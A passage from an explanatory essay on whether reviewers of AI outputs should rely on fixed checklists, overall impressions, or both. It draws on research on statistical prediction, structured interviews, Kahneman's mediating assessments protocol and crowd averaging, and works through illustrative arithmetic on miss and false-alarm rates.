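The rule had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 individual samples. The exception was a group of 38 students whose teachers' ratings predicted their achievement better than the rule did (0.74 compared with 0.54). Some of the rules had an unfair advantage because researchers had fitted the weights to the same people whose results they then predicted. With the strictest correction for this, the rule's lead disappeared on two of the five outcomes, but judgement did not do better than the rule on any of the five. Many of the experts also had an advantage, because they had more information about the candidates than the rule used.

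The rules were still far from accurate. A correlation of 0.44 leaves about four fifths of the variation in job performance unexplained.

Much of the rules' advantage comes from consistency. Kuncel and colleagues describe research in which researchers build a formula to imitate a particular judge. They work out from past decisions how much weight the judge gives each cue on average, then apply those weights to every case. The formula usually predicts better than the judge. A team could build such a formula from a reviewer's past scores for AI outputs, even without knowing the right answers, but it would reproduce any consistent bias in those scores.

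The exact weights matter less than one might expect. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes recommended deciding which cues count in favour and which against, putting them on a common scale, and adding them. Equal weights can be less accurate, however. For the engineers' roads, the best weighted sum had a correlation of 0.81 with accident rates, compared with 0.67 for equal weights, after Hammond and colleagues corrected both for fitting the sample. That correction was probably too large for the equal weights, because only their plus and minus signs came from the data. Their uncorrected correlation was 0.77.

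A team writing a rubric would therefore do better to decide which criteria to include before debating whether accuracy should count for 30% or 35%.

### Collecting the evidence and combining it

A rule needs values to combine, and often only a person can supply them. Many of the rules in the Kuncel analysis used ratings by people who had interviewed the candidates or watched them do exercises. Kuncel and colleagues conclude from earlier reviews that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it.

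Reviewers of AI outputs could likewise supply the ratings, even as quick impressions, and leave the combining to a fixed rule.

If a clinic adds up the marks for each item, a pleasant tone can make up for a wrong dosage. The clinic could instead reject every reply with a wrong dosage and average the marks for everything else.

A crude rule can also do worse than judgement, as fixed weights did against the raters' own scores in the translation experiments.

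The selection studies also concern predictions about people, with outcomes that emerged months or years later, whereas a reviewer of AI outputs usually looks for a fault that is already there. Consistency should help with both tasks, but it may help more with one than the other.

### Decisive facts that no rule contains

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to fixed rules. He imagined a formula that predicts very accurately whether a professor will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Similarly, an AI-drafted reply to a patient could pass every item on a checklist and still contain another patient's test results, if nobody had thought to list that fault.

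Letting reviewers overrule a rule allows them to correct its mistakes, but they may do so too often. Suppose a rule gives the right verdict on 900 of 1,000 outputs, and ten of its 100 mistakes involve a decisive fact that it has no item for. A reviewer who overrules it on exactly those ten raises the total to 910. If she also overrules it on 50 other outputs, chosen no better than at random, she turns about 45 right verdicts into wrong ones and about five wrong ones into right ones, so the total falls to about 870. Overruling yes-or-no verdicts raises the total only if more than half of the changes are correct.

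Experts in personnel selection do not seem to pass that test often. Kuncel and colleagues report that *C*, the lens model's measure of insight beyond the weighted sum, is typically zero or very small. Experts could still spot the occasional broken leg, since a fact that decides one case in a hundred would hardly affect a correlation. A team could let reviewers overrule the checklist only when a single fact would settle the matter, and ask them to write that fact down.

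### Structured interviews

Employers have long had to decide how far to trust an interviewer's overall impression. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and then judges the candidate. Interviewers using a structured format first rate several qualities separately, on scales fixed in advance, and then evaluate the candidate overall.

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, cite dozens of studies in which structured interviews led to more accurate decisions. They blame three features of impressions for the poor record of the unstructured kind:

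- An impression is simpler and more coherent than the person it describes, so an interviewer who takes a candidate for an extrovert asks questions that confirm it.
- It forms quickly and changes slowly.
- It gives some facts the wrong weight, as when a tall man with a deep voice seems a natural leader.

A fluent AI answer could mislead a reviewer in all these ways. For example, a confident first paragraph might make her read the rest more charitably.

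Their main example comes from the Israeli army. In 1956 Kahneman replaced interviewers' overall ratings of recruits, which had predicted performance poorly, with separate scores for six qualities: sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought and what people then called "masculine pride". The plain average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old ratings. After scoring the six qualities, the interviewers also made an intuitive prediction. It was useful too, and combining it with the scores worked best.

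The army's results support keeping an overall judgement alongside the itemised scores, as long as the scores come from a careful procedure. They don't show that intuition improves if it comes last, because the new interviews differed from the old ones in several ways at once. The late predictions may have been better because the interviewers had asked better questions, and they might have been just as good halfway through.

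### The mediating assessments protocol

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony turned the structured interview into a method for business decisions such as acquisitions. They call it the mediating assessments protocol, because separate assessments come between the evidence and the decision. It has three steps:

1. Choose a handful of key qualities in advance.
2. Rate each one from its own evidence, without letting other ratings or other people's opinions influence it.
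3. Discuss the overall decision only when all the ratings are complete.

When a company considers an acquisition, the team investigating the target ends each chapter of its report by rating how strongly the evidence in that chapter favours the deal. Board members consider the chapters one at a time, first individually and then together. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole until every rating is on display. However, a deal-breaker, such as evidence of accounting fraud, ends the discussion at once, so a single decisive fact can override the ratings.

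Kahneman told an interviewer that one purpose of the protocol was "basically to delay intuition", according to the NZ Herald.

When two people review an AI-drafted financial brief, one might check the figures against the filings while the other judges the explanations. They would compare ratings only after both had finished, then decide whether to send the brief.

The evidence differs from step to step. Research on structured interviews only indirectly supports choosing the qualities in advance, because those interviews also use standard questions and scales. The article supports independent ratings mainly with an argument. An investor who has just seen an impressive product demonstration may rate the company's managers too highly, and separate ratings should limit this halo effect. The case for delaying the overall judgement rests largely on the army interviews.

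The article's evidence for the whole protocol is the early experience of one venture capital firm. Its members said the new procedure had saved time and led to better decisions on several investments. The firm had no comparison group, and Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony acknowledge that measuring the effects will take years.

The last step is also hard to reconcile with the research on rules, because it uses judgement to combine the protocol's ratings when a formula could combine them. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against fixed weights because executives reject them and because the importance of one quality can depend on another. The executives' resistance doesn't show that fixed weights are less accurate. The second reason is sound in principle, but judges in the selection studies rarely gained much from such insights. A team that reviews hundreds of AI outputs a week also has far more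 data for testing a formula than a board that makes one large acquisition in ten years, and could compare the formula's results with its own judgements.

The venture capital firm also changed its rating scales. Its members ask whether a founder belongs with the six best they have met or with those in the second quartile, instead of calling her "strong". AI reviewers could easily do something similar by comparing an answer's clarity with a few saved examples.

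### Averaging intuitive and analytic judgements

An overall judgement can also serve as a second measurement, to average with the analytic one. Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, tested this in three experiments. In the first, 152 people estimated the dates of 40 historical events and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

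- The 51 people in the intuitive group had seven seconds per question and instructions to rely entirely on intuition.
- The 48 in the analytic group had unlimited time and instructions to think about their reasons and ignore first impressions.
- The 53 in the control group had unlimited time and no instructions about how to judge.

Keck and Tang then drew people at random, averaged their estimates and measured how far the average was from the true date. They repeated this 10,000 times for each kind and size of crowd. The table gives the average error in years:

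| People averaged | Analytic | Intuitive | Control | Half analytic, half intuitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 203 | 186 | 197 |
| 2 | 150 | 159 | 144 | 141 |
| 10 | 101 | 99 | 94 | 77 |
| 48 | 88 | 82 | 79 | 52 |

Neither mode was much better than the other, but large mixed crowds were clearly the most accurate. The reason is that errors cancel out only if they differ. Suppose two judgements have errors with the same variance, *σ*², and that *r* is the correlation between the errors. The variance of the error in their average is:

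(*σ*² + *σ*² + 2*rσ*²) / 4 = *σ*² × (1 + *r*) / 2

Averaging halves the variance if the errors are unrelated (*r* = 0) and doesn't reduce it if they are identical (*r* = 1). In the experiment, the correlation was 0.18 for two analytic judges, 0.07 for two intuitive ones and −0.03 for one of each. The formula gives 0.59, 0.54 and 0.49 of the original variance. The typical error depends on the square root of the variance, so it should be about 9% smaller for a mixed pair than for an analytic pair. It was actually about 6% smaller, at 141 years compared with 150.

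For *n* judgements, the share of the variance that remains is 1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*. As *n* grows, this share approaches *r*, so adding more analytic judges can't reduce the variance below 18% of its original value, but adding people who make different errors can.

The evidence is weaker for a team of only two reviewers. Mixed pairs did better than analytic pairs by about 8 years, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1 to 18, so the difference could be due to chance. They did better than control pairs, who judged in their own way, by less than 3 years.

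The other two experiments had similar results. In one, 98 people estimated the probabilities of the results of 48 football matches at the 2018 World Cup. Mixed pairs' estimates differed from the probabilities implied by betting odds by an average of 13.9 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for analytic pairs and 16.8 for intuitive pairs. In the other, each of 3,695 people estimated one person's weight from a photograph. The average error was 31.6 pounds for individual analytic judges and 39.5 for intuitive ones. But a mixed pair had an average error of 24.8 pounds, compared with 29.5 for an analytic pair. Adding a less accurate judgement therefore seems to have helped, although this difference too could be due to chance.

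In the largest crowds, groups of 30 analytic judges were off by 27 pounds on average and groups of 30 intuitive judges by 33, but a mixed group of 30 was off by only 20. If both modes had always erred in the same direction, the mixed group's error would have been about 30 pounds, so the two averages must often have been on opposite sides of the true weight. Keck and Tang did not measure how people reached their answers, so the experiments don't explain why.

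Different people supplied the intuitive and analytic judgements. One reviewer who gives both may carry an error from the first into the second, which would reduce the benefit of combining them. Keck and Tang also warn that adding intuitive judgements would probably do harm on tasks that require formal logic. Averaging suits quantities, such as a quality score from 0 to 100, so a decision to pass or reject an output needs a different way of combining two reviewers' judgements.

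### When either reviewer can reject

Suppose one reviewer works from a checklist and misses 30% of faulty outputs, while another judges by overall impression and misses 40%. If the team rejects every output that either reviewer rejects, it accepts a faulty output only when both miss it. If their misses are independent, the team accepts 12% of faulty outputs (0.30 × 0.40).

The two reviewers' misses may not be independent. The share of faulty outputs that both miss can range from zero, if they never overlook the same one, to 30%, if the second overlooks everything that the first does. The two readers of the financial brief came close to having no misses in common, since she found the wrong figure and he found the wrong explanation. But both would probably pass a late fee that starts on the wrong date if neither knew the company's rule.

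Rejecting an output when either reviewer rejects it also increases false alarms. If the checklist reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound outputs, the other reviewer wrongly rejects 15%, and their mistakes are independent, the team passes 76.5% of sound outputs (0.90 × 0.85) and wrongly rejects the other 23.5%.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 outputs, 50 of them faulty, and assumes independence throughout:

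| Who must reject | Faulty outputs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist reviewer alone | 15 | 95 |
| Impression reviewer alone | 20 | 143 |
| Either one | 6 | 223 |
| Both | 29 | 14 |

Rejecting an output when either reviewer rejects it catches 9 more faults than the checklist reviewer alone, but causes 128 more false alarms. This rule is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. Sensitivity (*d′*) barely improves, from 1.8 for the checklist reviewer to 1.9 for the pair, so most of the extra catches come from rejecting more readily.

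The team could make better use of the second reviewer by sending only the disagreements to a third person with access to the sources. The two reviewers would disagree on about 232 outputs, 23 of them faulty. If the third person judged all of these correctly, the team would still miss 6 faulty outputs and wrongly reject 14 sound ones. This works only if the first two reviewers don't see each other's verdicts. If one defers to the other, they will disagree less often but overlook more of the same faults.

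### Which judgement comes first

When one person judges in both ways, the first judgement can influence the second. Hammond and colleagues showed the engineers the film strips first because Jones and Harris had found in 1982 that explicit analysis changes later intuitive judgements, but not the reverse. The auditors who became more lenient after an irrelevant disclosure checklist fit the first half of that finding.

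If the finding holds generally, a reviewer should record an overall impression before opening the checklist, so that neither affects the other. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony recommend the opposite order because they believe first impressions distort later ratings.

Both views may be right, but about different kinds of item. An engineer writing a formula for any rural road has little use for his impression of one road, and a reviewer confirming that a filing gives net income as $421 million has little use for her impression of the answer. But if she has to rate an answer's clarity from one to five, her first impression may largely determine the rating.

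The best order also depends on what the overall judgement is for. Reviewers who make it first can notice a fault that the list doesn't cover, before a page of ticks makes the output look sound. Making it last means they can take account of everything they found using the list, as the army interviewers did in their predictions.

A reviewer could combine an overall judgement with a checklist by noting a first score and anything that looked wrong, completing the checklist, and then giving a final score. She might defend her first score, as radiologists may when they commit to a reading before seeing an AI suggestion. Giving the checklist to one person and the overall judgement to another avoids this problem, but two people must then read every output.
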